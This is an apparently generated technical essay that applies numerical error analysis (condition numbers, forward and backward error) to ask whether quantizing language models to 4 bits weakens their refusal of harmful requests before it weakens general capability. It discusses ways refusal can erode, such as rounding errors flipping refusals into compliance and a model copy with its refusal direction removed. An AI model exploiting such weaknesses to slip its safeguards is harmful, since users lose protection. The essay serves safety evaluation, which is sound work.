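# Numerical error analysis and the fragility of refusal in low-precision language models

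## Low-precision inference, refusal, and the prediction to be tested

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with the numbers that represent a text. Quantization stores or computes these numbers in fewer bits, mainly to save memory, by rounding each to one of a small set of values. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, takes up about 15 GiB at 16 bits per weight. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, cut that by 69% with a popular 4-bit method.

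Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they usually test refusal on the original model. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the copy on a laptop or phone is usually a 4-bit version, often made by a third party with a single command. People tend to check this version's capability but assume, without testing, that it still refuses harmful requests.

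Numerical error analysis studies how rounding errors grow during a calculation, and its main tools are older than neural networks. The questions here are whether those tools can predict which learned behaviors break when a model is rounded to lower precision, and whether refusal breaks before general capabilities do.

### From a prompt to a token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, lay out the standard calculation. The model looks up a vector for each token. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer of the network (a transformer) adds its output. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on each token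 separately. Both normalize the stream before they use it:

x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + Feedforward(norm(x))

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and a decoding rule picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and repeats the calculation.

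Softmax keeps the logits in order, so under greedy decoding a rounding error changes the next token only if it changes which logit is largest. Greedy decoding also makes the effect of rounding easier to isolate. When Kaya regenerated 100 replies from unchanged weights in each of two models, every reply matched the original, so later differences had to come from the rounding.

Attention needs a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. It scores the current token against all the keys, then averages the values using weights derived from those scores. The program stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache can take more memory than the model's weights. *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 540-billion-parameter model whose cache takes 3 TB, three times the size of its weights, when handling 512 texts of 2,048 tokens.

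### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number has the form ±m × 2^e, with m (the significand) between 1 and 2. The exponent bits set the range of the format and the significand bits set its fineness. If the significand has p bits, counting a leading 1 that hardware does not store, then rounding a number x to the nearest available value gives

fl(x) = x(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u = 2^-p.

Here u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error from rounding one number. The rule holds when x is within the format's normal range. The bit layouts below follow *Hawkeye* (2026) and, for the two 8-bit formats, *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026).

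| Format | Exponent bits | p | Unit roundoff u | Largest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32 | 8 | 24 | 2^-24 (0.000006%) | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 11 | 2^-11 (0.05%) | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 2^-8 (0.4%) | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 4 | 2^-4 (6.25%) | 448 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 3 | 2^-3 (12.5%) | 57,344 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but far less precision. Logits of 20.03 and 20.05, which FP16 would keep distinct, both round to 20 in BF16 because neighboring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

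The error is often smaller than in pure 16-bit arithmetic, because the matrix units on current chips multiply 16-bit inputs but add the products in FP32. But Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* that BF16 has no rounding specification, so two vendors' chips may round differently.

### Four-bit integers with a shared scale

Four bits allow only sixteen values. Quantization methods usually store weights as small integers, with each group of neighboring weights sharing one scale s. Each weight w becomes an integer q = round(w/s), clipped to the range −8 to 7, and the model later uses s × q in its place. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) sets the scale to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 8.

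Take six weights whose largest magnitude is 0.80, so that s = 0.10:

| Original weight | w/s | Stored integer | Weight in use | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| −0.27 | −2.7 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.56 | 5.6 | 6 | 0.60 | +0.04 |

The last column shows some entries of the rounding error E, the matrix of quantized weights minus the original weights W. The quantized model therefore has exactly the weights W + E. Apart from clipping, no error exceeds half a step, which is 0.05 here. In a floating-point format this limit would shrink with the weight, but here it is absolute, so the small weight 0.04 is rounded to 0.

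One large weight also coarsens the rounding for its whole group. If −0.80 had been −1.60, the step would have doubled for all six weights. Smaller groups limit this effect to fewer weights, but each group needs its own scale. Kaya's main 4-bit format stores a scale and an offset for every 64 weights, so it uses 4.5 bits per weight in total. With groups of 32, the same format uses 5 bits per weight.

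### What each method rounds

Round-to-nearest, AWQ, GPTQ, NF4 and the GGUF builds all round the weights but generally leave the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from a prompt, in 16 bits or more.

- Round-to-nearest sends each weight to its closest level, as in the table above, without looking at any data.
- AWQ protects the weights that multiply large activations. It scales them up before rounding and scales the matching inputs down, which shrinks their share of the error. Lin and colleagues arrived at this after finding that about 1% of the weight channels did most of the damage when rounded.
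- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the columns still to come, so as to cancel the error made so far. Its target is the layer's output on some sample text, and a weight may end up away from its own nearest level.
- NF4, from Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, replaces the evenly spaced integers with sixteen levels that fit a bell curve, denser near zero, where most weights are. Blocks of 64 weights share a scale. The program converts the weights back to BF16 before multiplying.
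- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and it covers many recipes. Q4_0 is round-to-nearest in blocks of 32. The "K-quants", such as Q4_K_M, use blocks of 256 with smaller groups inside them, and some mix bit widths. GGUF builds keep selected tensors, such as the normalization weights, at higher precision, and some llama.cpp routines briefly round activations to 8 bits as well.

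Format names give only an approximate bit width. Kaya's Q4_K_M files used 5.0 bits per weight, so two "4-bit" builds of the same model can differ in size as well as in their errors.

KV-cache quantization rounds the stored keys and values but not the weights. Liu and colleagues give each key channel (one coordinate of the key vectors) its own scales, because a few channels have very large entries. They scale the values token by token and keep the most recent tokens at full precision. A simpler option is to store the whole cache in FP8. The error from weight rounding is the same E for every prompt, whereas cache error depends on the text and grows with the conversation, so a single analysis may not fit both.

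### Training and measuring refusal

Models learn to refuse in a later stage of training, after they have learned to predict text. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer, or direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. A known side effect is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. Xue and colleagues trace it to harmless wording in the harmful training examples, which the model learns to treat as a cue to refuse.

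To measure refusal, researchers give a model a fixed set of harmful prompts and label every reply. The refusal rate is the share of prompts the model declines, and the compliance rate is the share where it does what the prompt asked. These need not add up to 100%, since a damaged model may produce gibberish. Researchers measure over-refusal with a separate set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful prompts alone.

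There are too many replies for people to read, so another language model usually labels them. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found 92% agreement between automatic labels and those of human experts. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared two automatic judges on 11,470 items and found 89.9% agreement, though two models can make the same mistakes.

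Kaya's check was less reassuring. In a test that forced the model to begin its reply compliantly, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, compared with 38.3% according to the human labels. Much of the gap came from replies that were cut off at the length limit just as the model began to comply. I therefore trust a difference between two builds under one judge more than either absolute rate, though the difference can also be distorted if one build's replies are cut off more often.

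A flip is one decision that differs between the original and the low-precision model. Suppose the original refuses 80 of 100 prompts. After quantization, 5 of those refusals become answers, and 4 prompts that it used to answer become refusals. Churn, the share of decisions that flip in either direction, is 9%, while the refusal rate shifts by −1 point. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, use another measure, the share of original refusals that turn into compliance, which here would be 5/80, or 6.25%. That measure excludes flips toward refusal, so it is above zero even when flips in both directions cancel and leave the refusal rate unchanged.

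### Measuring general capability

The usual check on a quantized model is perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The other common check is accuracy on benchmarks, such as school mathematics problems or multiple-choice exams.

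Kurt ran both on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Build | Perplexity | Mean of five benchmarks | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 original | 7.32 | 69.47% | 77.63% |
| Q8_0 | 7.33 | 69.41% | 77.48% |
| Q4_K_M | 7.56 | 69.15% | 77.41% |
| Q3_K_S | 8.96 | 65.49% | 68.31% |

None of these columns measures how a model responds to harmful requests, though numbers like those in the Q4_K_M row are why people think 4-bit copies lose almost no quality. Xu and colleagues write, "Refusal is a behavior, not a likelihood". A quantized model can predict safe text well and still comply with a request that the original would have refused.

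A model can lose much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests without scoring lower on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a copy of Llama 3.1 8B from which others had removed the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations along which refused prompts differ from answered ones. The copy scored 73.9% on the multiple-choice test, the same as the original, but only 63% of its replies to open-ended harmful questions were safe, compared with 93% for the original.

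### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting refusal to break first, and for expecting numerical analysis to say when, runs as follows:

1. Low precision is a small perturbation of known size.
2. One can calculate how much the network amplifies that perturbation.
3. A behavior changes when the amplified error exceeds its margin, meaning the lead of the model's preferred option over the runner-up.
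4. Refusal has smaller margins than general capabilities, or it lies in more sensitive directions.

So refusal should fail at a higher precision than general capabilities do, and one should be able to calculate in advance the precision at which refusal fails. As a model is reduced from 8 bits to 4 to 3, refusal should degrade at an earlier step than perplexity or benchmark accuracy.

The first two premises are ordinary numerical analysis. Budzinskiy and colleagues treat quantization as rounding with a given unit roundoff. They then bound the condition number of each part of the network, which is the factor by which that part can magnify a small relative change in its input. They also bound the forward error, which is the gap between the computed output and the exact one.

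The six weights above show why amplification matters. Their rounding error is about 6% of their size, measured by root-sum-of-squares. When all six inputs equal 1, the exact output is −0.04, but the rounded weights give −0.10. The large terms nearly cancel, so most of the rounded output is error.

Premise 4, the only one specifically about refusal, contains two ideas, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that refusals are decided by small margins. The second is the geometric idea, argued for by Xu and colleagues, that perplexity averages over everything the model represents, while refusal depends on a few directions that rounding may distort more.

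Either half of the conclusion can also be true without the other. If premise 4 holds but nobody can calculate the amplification usefully, refusal will break before other behaviors, but it will not be possible to calculate when. If the calculation works but refusal has ordinary margins, its failures will be predictable but will come no earlier than those of other behaviors.

The four premises also don't guarantee that the refusal rate will fall. An error that exceeds a margin can change a decision in either direction, so the model may answer a prompt it barely refused before, or refuse one it barely answered. Small margins alone are a reason to expect changes in both directions, but the refusal rate falls only if more prompts switch from refusal to compliance than from compliance to refusal.

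## Condition numbers and forward error inside a transformer

The argument above needs a way to calculate how far a network amplifies a small error. The standard tool is the condition number. It is a property of the function and the input, not of the arithmetic, so the same condition number applies to errors from BF16, from a 4-bit format or from anything else. Multiplying it by the size of the input error gives an estimate of the forward error in the output. (Forward error has nothing to do with the "forward pass", the machine-learning term for one run of a network.)

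### Two ways to measure amplification

Let f be a function that turns a vector x into a vector f(x). Its Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives: the entry J_ij is the rate at which output i changes with input j. A small change Δx in the input changes the output by about JΔx. To get a relative measure, one compares this change with the sizes of the input and the output, either for whole vectors or entry by entry:

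normwise: κ = ‖J‖ ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

componentwise: κ_c = max_i Σ_j |J_ij| |x_j| / |f_i(x)|

Here ‖x‖ is the length of a vector, and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch one. In the normwise measure, a large relative error in a tiny entry hardly counts. The componentwise measure limits the relative error of every output entry, however small, but it requires every input entry to be accurate too. For small errors, both give the same rule:

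relative forward error ≲ condition number × relative input error.

Subtracting nearly equal numbers can greatly amplify relative error. The function f(x) = x − 1 has J = 1, so at x = 1.01 its condition number is 1.01/0.01 = 101. Rounding x to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%, but can change the result by up to about 40%.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the actual error may be far below it. The six weights from the previous section had a rounding error of about 6% of their size. If a weighted sum applies these weights w to six inputs x, its normwise condition number for changes in the weights is ‖w‖‖x‖/|w·x|.

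| Inputs | Exact output | Output with rounded weights | Condition number | Limit on relative error | Actual relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equal to 1 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 65 | 415% | 150% |
| 1 or −1, matching the sign of each weight | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.2 | 8% | 0% |

Both rows use the same rounded weights. In the first row, the terms nearly cancel, which makes the condition number large. In the second, the terms add up and the individual errors happen to cancel. So the effect of a fixed rounding error on the output depends heavily on the input.

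The componentwise measure works badly for this example because it depends on the largest relative error in any weight, and rounding the weight 0.04 to 0 is an error of 100%. With a componentwise condition number of 2.10/0.04 = 52.5, the bound on the output's relative error is 5,250%. Componentwise analysis is better suited to floating-point formats, which keep the relative error of every number small, than to a 4-bit integer grid.

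### Rounding inside a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer consists of products Wx, where W is a weight matrix and x a vector with d entries. Each entry of the result is a sum of d products, and every multiplication and addition can round. The classical worst-case bound is

|fl(Wx) − Wx| ≤ γ |W||x|, with γ = du/(1 − du),

where fl(Wx) is the computed product, u is the unit roundoff, and the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. The bound holds only if du is less than 1. Because the right-hand side contains |W||x| and not |Wx|, cancellation matters here too: dividing both sides by |Wx| turns the bound into γ times a componentwise condition number.

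Llama 3.1 8B has vectors of width d = 4,096. If a chip added the products in BF16, du would be 4,096 × 2^-8 = 16, and the bound would not apply. In FP32, du is 4,096 × 2^-24, or about 0.00024. Most of the error then comes from storage, because rounding both W and x to BF16 beforehand can add an error of up to 0.8% of |W||x|, 32 times as much as the FP32 additions can.

Worst-case bounds assume that all d rounding errors have the same sign. Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary (2019) showed that if the errors are independent and average zero, then with high probability the factor du shrinks to a modest constant times √d · u. For d = 4,096 in BF16, du is 16 and √d · u is 0.25, so a sum would still be poor, though much better than the worst case. In FP32, √d · u is 0.000004.

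Real rounding errors don't always meet those conditions. Suppose a program adds 4,096 ones in BF16. The total stops at 256, because BF16 has no number between 256 and 258 and the tie at 257 rounds down to 256. Every later addition makes an error in the same direction, and the final answer is 94% too small. A probabilistic bound is a better guide to typical error, while a worst-case bound also covers cases like this one.

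Budzinskiy and colleagues use worst-case bounds and allow different precisions in different parts of the calculation. This matters because a single u cannot describe a model with 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations and 32-bit sums. They analyze the transformer part by part. The derivations below show where the main condition numbers come from.

### Normalization

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models normalize the residual stream with RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned factor γ_i (unrelated to the γ above). Let s_j be entry j's share of the sum of squares. If each entry x_j has a small relative error δ_j, output i has a relative error of about

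δ_i − Σ_j s_j δ_j.

If every |δ_j| is at most ε, the worst case is 2(1 − s_i)ε, so the componentwise condition number of RMSNorm is at most 2 for any input. A similar calculation gives a normwise condition number of exactly 1 if the learned factors are all equal.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the vector's mean. This subtraction has the same problem as x − 1. Budzinskiy and colleagues found that LayerNorm's relative componentwise error becomes very large when an entry is close to the mean, and concluded that RMSNorm appears to be more stable.

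One huge coordinate can make mean subtraction inaccurate by moving the mean close to other coordinates. Suppose one coordinate out of 4,096 has the value 4,096 and the rest average about zero. The mean is then about 1. A coordinate of 1.01 should become 0.01 after the subtraction, but BF16 stores 1.01 as 1.0078, so the computed difference is 0.0078, an error of 22%.

The inaccurate entry contributes little to the next matrix product because LayerNorm has just made it tiny. For LayerNorm with equal learned factors, the normwise condition number is √(1 + μ²/σ²), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the vector. The huge coordinate raises σ to about 64 while μ is only 1, so the condition number is almost exactly 1. A componentwise bound can therefore be huge even when the vector as a whole stays accurate. The right measure depends on whether a later layer multiplies the tiny entry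 by something large.

### Softmax and attention

In attention, softmax turns the scores z into the weights p. If each score has a small absolute error Δz_j, the relative error of weight p_i is about

Δz_i − Σ_j p_j Δz_j.

This has the same form as the RMSNorm formula, but it depends on the absolute errors in the scores, which grow with the size of the scores. A BF16 score between 16 and 32 can be off by up to 0.0625, enough to change an attention weight by up to 12.5%. For a score between 2 and 4, the error is at most 0.008 and the change at most 1.6%.

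Programs also need to prevent overflow, since the exponential of 12 is about 163,000 and the FP16 maximum is 65,504. They use the shifted form, which subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, so the largest exponential is 1. In exact arithmetic the weights stay the same, because the shift multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The subtraction can introduce rounding error, but the error is largest for scores far below the maximum, whose weights are tiny. A score 20 below the maximum has a weight of at most about two billionths.

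If each attention score is off by at most η, the absolute changes in the attention weights sum to at most η, so the weighted average of the value vectors moves by at most η times the length of the longest value vector. Neither this bound nor the growth rate in Budzinskiy and colleagues' whole-network bound depends on the number of tokens. A long prompt therefore doesn't in itself make attention more sensitive to errors in its scores, even though attention may average over many thousands of tokens. Computing the average adds some rounding error, but little in FP32.

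Attention scores come from products of keys and queries, so their error depends on the sizes of those vectors and on any cancellation between their entries. Budzinskiy and colleagues accordingly identify the product of the key and query weight matrices as a strong influence on rounding error.

### Bounding the whole network

When one function feeds another, the condition number of their composition is at most the product of their condition numbers. Over 32 layers, a condition number of 1.05 per layer allows a total amplification of up to 4.8, while a condition number of 2 allows up to 4.3 billion.

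The residual stream softens this somewhat. A layer computes x + f(x), so an existing error e becomes about e + J_f e, where J_f is the Jacobian of f, plus whatever new rounding error the layer makes. The first term passes through unamplified, and only the second depends on the layer's sensitivity. For L identical layers, Budzinskiy and colleagues' bound grows as

(1 + 4√d · σ_max(|W_k|ᵀ|W_q|) · σ_max(W_kᵀW_q) / σ_min(W_kᵀW_q))^L.

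W_k and W_q are the key and query matrices. σ_max and σ_min are a matrix's largest and smallest singular values, which are the most and the least it can stretch a vector. The 1 comes from the residual stream, and the rest comes from attention.

For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, with d = 4,096 and 32 layers, 4√d is 256. Even if both of the other factors were 1, the bound would grow to 257^32, or about 10^77. No hardware number format has a unit roundoff small enough to make that bound useful. The formula also assumes square key and query matrices, but attention heads in such models are much narrower than the residual stream (128 dimensions against 4,096). For a single head, the smallest singular value of the product is therefore zero and the ratio is infinite.

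The bound can still help compare designs, since it shows that large or nearly singular key-query products and greater depth could increase the error. It cannot predict whether a given 4-bit model will work.

The analysis is pessimistic partly because it assumes the worst case, in which every error lines up with the most sensitive direction of every layer. But it can also underestimate error, because it treats quantization as plain rounding with a unit roundoff. That fits BF16 and FP8 but not a 4-bit integer grid, and it fits GPTQ even less well because GPTQ doesn't always round to the nearest level. The analysis also leaves out errors in the KV cache.

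### What happens to errors in real models

Basu (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, measured how errors actually grow from layer to layer. The experiment added a small perturbation to the embeddings, the vectors that start the residual stream, and compared the disturbed run with the original at every layer. If h is the stream and e the error, the quantity of interest is

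V = ‖e‖² / ‖h‖²,

the squared relative error. The ratio ρ of V after a layer to V before it is below 1 when the relative error shrinks.

In GPT-2 Small, the relative error shrank at all 11 steps between layers because the residual stream grew faster than the error, not because the layers damped the error. Across the first layer, the stream became 11 times longer while the error, going by Basu's figures, grew about 5.5 times, so the relative error halved. Basu's estimates of how strongly the sublayers could amplify an error ranged from about 300 to 13,000, and a worst-case bound would have to use figures like these.

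The results were less consistent for larger models. The last column of this table comes from a separate test, in which Basu pruned each model by setting half its weights to zero.

| Model | Steps where relative error shrank | Largest ρ | Perplexity after pruning, as a multiple of the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 | 120 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 | 122 |
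| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 | 42,922 |

Even where ρ is above 1, the error grows only modestly. A ρ of 1.33 means that the relative error grew by 15% in that layer, far less than the factor of 257. So the exponential growth allowed by the worst-case bound did not happen in any of the five models, at least for perturbations of this kind.

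Error amplification alone did not predict how much pruning would damage a model. GPT-2 Small shrank errors at every step but did much worse under pruning than Mistral-7B, which amplified them at 14 of 31 steps. Basu combined amplification with model width in a formula that correctly ranked all five models by robustness, though one of its constants had been fitted. The formula predicted that a sixth model, TinyLlama-1.1B, would be the most robust, but it came third, with perplexity rising 58-fold.

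The effect of an error also depends on where it starts. Basu replaced individual weight matrices of GPT-2 Small with sparse, low-rank approximations, and the effects spanned five orders of magnitude. Compressing only the first feedforward matrix of the first layer raised perplexity from 23 to 459,927. Compressing the same kind of matrix in the fourth layer or later raised it by less than 4 points. Basu's explanation is that the first layer normally shrinks errors from the embeddings, but an error made inside that layer's feedforward block enters too late to be shrunk.

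None of this compression was quantization, so the magnitudes should not be carried over to 4-bit models. They varied widely even between pruning methods. When half the weights in GPT-2 Small's first feedforward matrices were removed, a crude method raised perplexity by 438 points, while one that took activations into account raised it by 5.4. Mistral-7B had no catastrophic layer even when Basu removed 90% of the weights in one layer at a time. The ordering of matrix types by sensitivity held up better. Under the activation-aware method, feedforward matrices were more sensitive than attention matrices in Mistral-7B. The ordering was less clear in GPT-2 Small, where the combined query, key and value matrices were more sensitive than either type of feedforward matrix under that method.

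Basu also used the proof checker Lean to verify error bounds for individual matrix products, of the form ‖Ŵx − Wx‖ ≤ ‖Ŵ − W‖ ‖x‖, where Ŵ is the compressed matrix. The bounds held in all of the more than 14,000 GPT-2 configurations tested, even as perplexity rose into the hundreds of thousands, because they limit the error in a single product but not its effect on the rest of the network.

### Predicting fragile layers

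A worst-case formula might still rank layers or inputs correctly, even if its absolute values are far too large. Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, built a predictor on this idea. Each layer gets a score based on

κ_softmax (1 + κ_score) κ(V) ‖W_O‖ + κ_eff + C_LN.

κ_score measures cancellation when the model forms the attention scores, κ_softmax the sensitivity of softmax at the current weights, and κ(V) the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the value vectors taken together. W_O is the matrix that carries the attention output back to the stream. The last two terms cover the feedforward block and LayerNorm. Softmax is most sensitive when two scores are nearly tied for first place, and much less so when one token takes almost all the weight.

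The October 2025 version of the paper tried this on Tiny-ViT, a small vision transformer, as it learned to classify the tiny images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Baek trained it for 160 steps at widths of 96 and 128, with five random seeds, and measured how far the activations in FP16 and BF16 differed from those in FP32. After multiplication by the unit roundoff, the predictor had a correlation of 0.984 with the measured error on a logarithmic scale. (Baek's unit roundoff is twice the one used here, which doesn't affect correlations.)

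That figure probably overstates how well the theory predicts error. BF16 has eight times the unit roundoff of FP16, so even a predictor based only on the format would separate the points into two groups. The rank correlation, which is less affected by the distance between groups, was 0.871. In the same study, κ_softmax rose 16 to 24 training steps before the error did, so it has some value as a warning during training.

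A later version of Baek's paper used a harder test, on GPT-2. Each of 18 runs kept one format and one text length and compared 96 stretches of text, so the predictor had to distinguish inputs within a single precision. Its average correlation with the final error was 0.37, which explains only about 14% of the variation. The correlation fell to 0.21 when Baek left out the factors for amplification by later layers, which suggests that the theory captures some of how errors travel. Baek also replaced one low-precision layer at a time with its FP32 version to see which layers mattered most. The predictor put pairs of layers in the right order 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

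The original version of Baek's theorem requires ‖J_f‖ < 1 for every residual block, and its bound is vacuous otherwise. Basu's estimates for the sublayers of GPT-2 Small were hundreds of times larger than this limit. The predictor may still work to some extent as an index of risk on GPT-2, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Predicting which texts suffer

The best support for this view comes from experiments on 3-bit and 4-bit language models. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much quantization increased the average −log p per token in each of 10,000 web documents, cut to 512 tokens. They compared four models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, under GPTQ, AWQ, NormalFloat (the family that includes NF4) and EfficientQAT, which also trains the model to work at low precision.

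The methods round weights in quite different ways, but they tended to produce large errors on the same documents. Across 50 pairs of quantized models, the correlation between the errors averaged 0.82, though it was 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. Chang and colleagues also listed the 10% of documents with the largest errors under each method. The average overlap between two lists (documents in both, divided by documents in either) was 0.51, compared with about 0.05 by chance.

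We would expect this agreement if amplification is a property of the function and the input, as the condition number is. Similar rounding errors surely explain part of it, since GPTQ and AWQ reached a correlation of 0.96 on Llama3-70B. But they seem unlikely to explain all of it, because EfficientQAT, which changes the weights by training, still had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with the other methods on that model.

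Chang and colleagues could also predict from the original model alone which documents would have larger quantization errors. Documents with a smaller residual stream magnitude tended to have larger errors. In the final layer, the correlation between this magnitude and 3-bit error averaged −0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B, −0.76 for Llama3-8B, −0.78 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and −0.80 for Llama3-70B.

The direction of this effect is surprising, since AWQ rests on the finding that large activations do the most damage. Chang and colleagues trace it to RMSNorm. In the last few layers, the learned factors are often smallest for the coordinates with the most extreme values. A stream that owes its length to such outliers therefore comes out of normalization shorter than one without them. Here is an invented example with four coordinates and learned factors of 0.1, 1, 1 and 1:

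| Residual stream | Length before RMSNorm | After RMSNorm | Length after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | 10.1 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.39 |
| (2, 1, 1, 1) | 2.6 | (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76) | 1.32 |

The next weight matrix carries a rounding error E, so it adds an error of Eh to its output, where h is the normalized vector. The second stream is shorter before normalization, but its h is more than three times as long, so the bound on its error is more than three times as high. The measurements are consistent with this, since the size of h had a correlation above 0.6 with the error in the feedforward block's output in most upper layers.

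Basu's measure suggests that the same pattern may also arise because an error of a given length is a larger fraction of a short stream than of a long one. Both effects would make short streams fragile, and the correlations alone can't separate them.

Locating the damage was harder than predicting it. For the documents that suffered most, the model relied heavily on its later layers to settle its predictions. Restoring those layers' weights to 16 bits reduced perplexity only slightly, because the activations arriving from earlier layers already carried accumulated errors. Restoring the outputs of the feedforward gates, which multiply the feedforward block's other activations and so control how much of each gets through, helped substantially. Methods that keep selected parts of a model in higher precision therefore have to deal with errors that do harm in a different part of the model from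 where they arise.

### An error's size and its effect on a reply

Chang and colleagues' results suggest a quick test for refusal, in which one runs the original model on harmful prompts, records the length of the residual stream in the late layers, and checks whether the prompts with short streams are the ones that flip after quantization. Their data cannot settle this, since they measured web text and factual questions. The documents with large errors covered diverse topics, and rare facts were affected less than common ones. The theory does not imply that harmful requests have shorter streams than harmless ones.

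A more basic limitation of a forward bound is that it can show where an error may grow and how long the error vector may become, but not the vector's direction, which also affects the model's decision. Suppose a model is choosing between a first token that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The difference between their logits is the dot product of the final normalized vector with a fixed vector, the difference between the two tokens' rows in the last matrix. An error perpendicular to that fixed vector does not affect the choice between these two tokens, however long it is. A much shorter error parallel to it can turn a refusal into an answer, and the same error with its sign reversed makes the refusal more secure. Two 4-bit builds with equal forward error can therefore change the decision on different prompts, and predicting which ones requires knowing the specific rounding error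 in each build.

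## Backward error and the effect of the specific rounding error

A forward bound traces an error from the weights to the output. Backward error analysis starts from the computed output and looks for the smallest change to the inputs or weights that would make this output exactly right. Numerical analysts use it to tell whether a bad result comes from a poor calculation or a sensitive problem. For a quantized model, it restates an error in the output as a change to the weights, where the rounding error E is known exactly.

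### Splitting an error in two

For a function f, an input x and a computed result ŷ, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, define the relative backward error as

the smallest ε for which ŷ = f(x + Δx), with |Δx| ≤ ε|x| in every entry.

One can also measure the change by the length of the whole vector, and let the weights change as well as the input. The rule from the previous section then becomes

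forward error ≲ condition number × backward error.

With every input equal to 1, the six weights from the earlier sections give an output of −0.04 before rounding and −0.10 after, a forward error of 150%. The smallest change to the original weights that would produce −0.10 is to lower each by 0.01, a backward error of 2.3% relative to the length of the weight vector. The condition number is 65, and 65 × 2.3% is about 150%. The large output error therefore comes almost entirely from the sum's sensitivity to small changes in the weights.

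The actual rounding error was about 6%, larger than the backward error of 2.3%. A backward error only has to account for one output, while the rounded weights produce the outputs for all inputs.

An algorithm is backward stable if its backward error is always about as small as the unit roundoff. If the data are uncertain, a backward error no larger than that uncertainty is good enough, because the computed result is exact for data that could be the true data.

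### Rounding during the calculation

Beuzeville and colleagues bound the backward error of a feedforward network, in which each layer computes φ(Ax) from a weight matrix A and an activation function φ. Each entry of Ax is a sum of n products. Rounding multiplies every product by a factor close to 1, and one can assign that factor to the weight, so the computed sum is the exact sum for slightly different weights. The activation function adds a relative error of up to ℓu, where ℓ is a small constant. To express this as a change in the weights too, one divides it by the condition number κ_φ of the activation function. Altogether, the computed layer is an exact layer with weights A + ΔA, where to first order

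|ΔA| ≤ (n + ℓ/κ_φ) u |A|.

The same holds for the next layer, which takes this layer's computed output as its input. The whole network's computed output is therefore the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. The bound on the change in weights doesn't contain the product of the layers' condition numbers that made the forward bound for a transformer so large.

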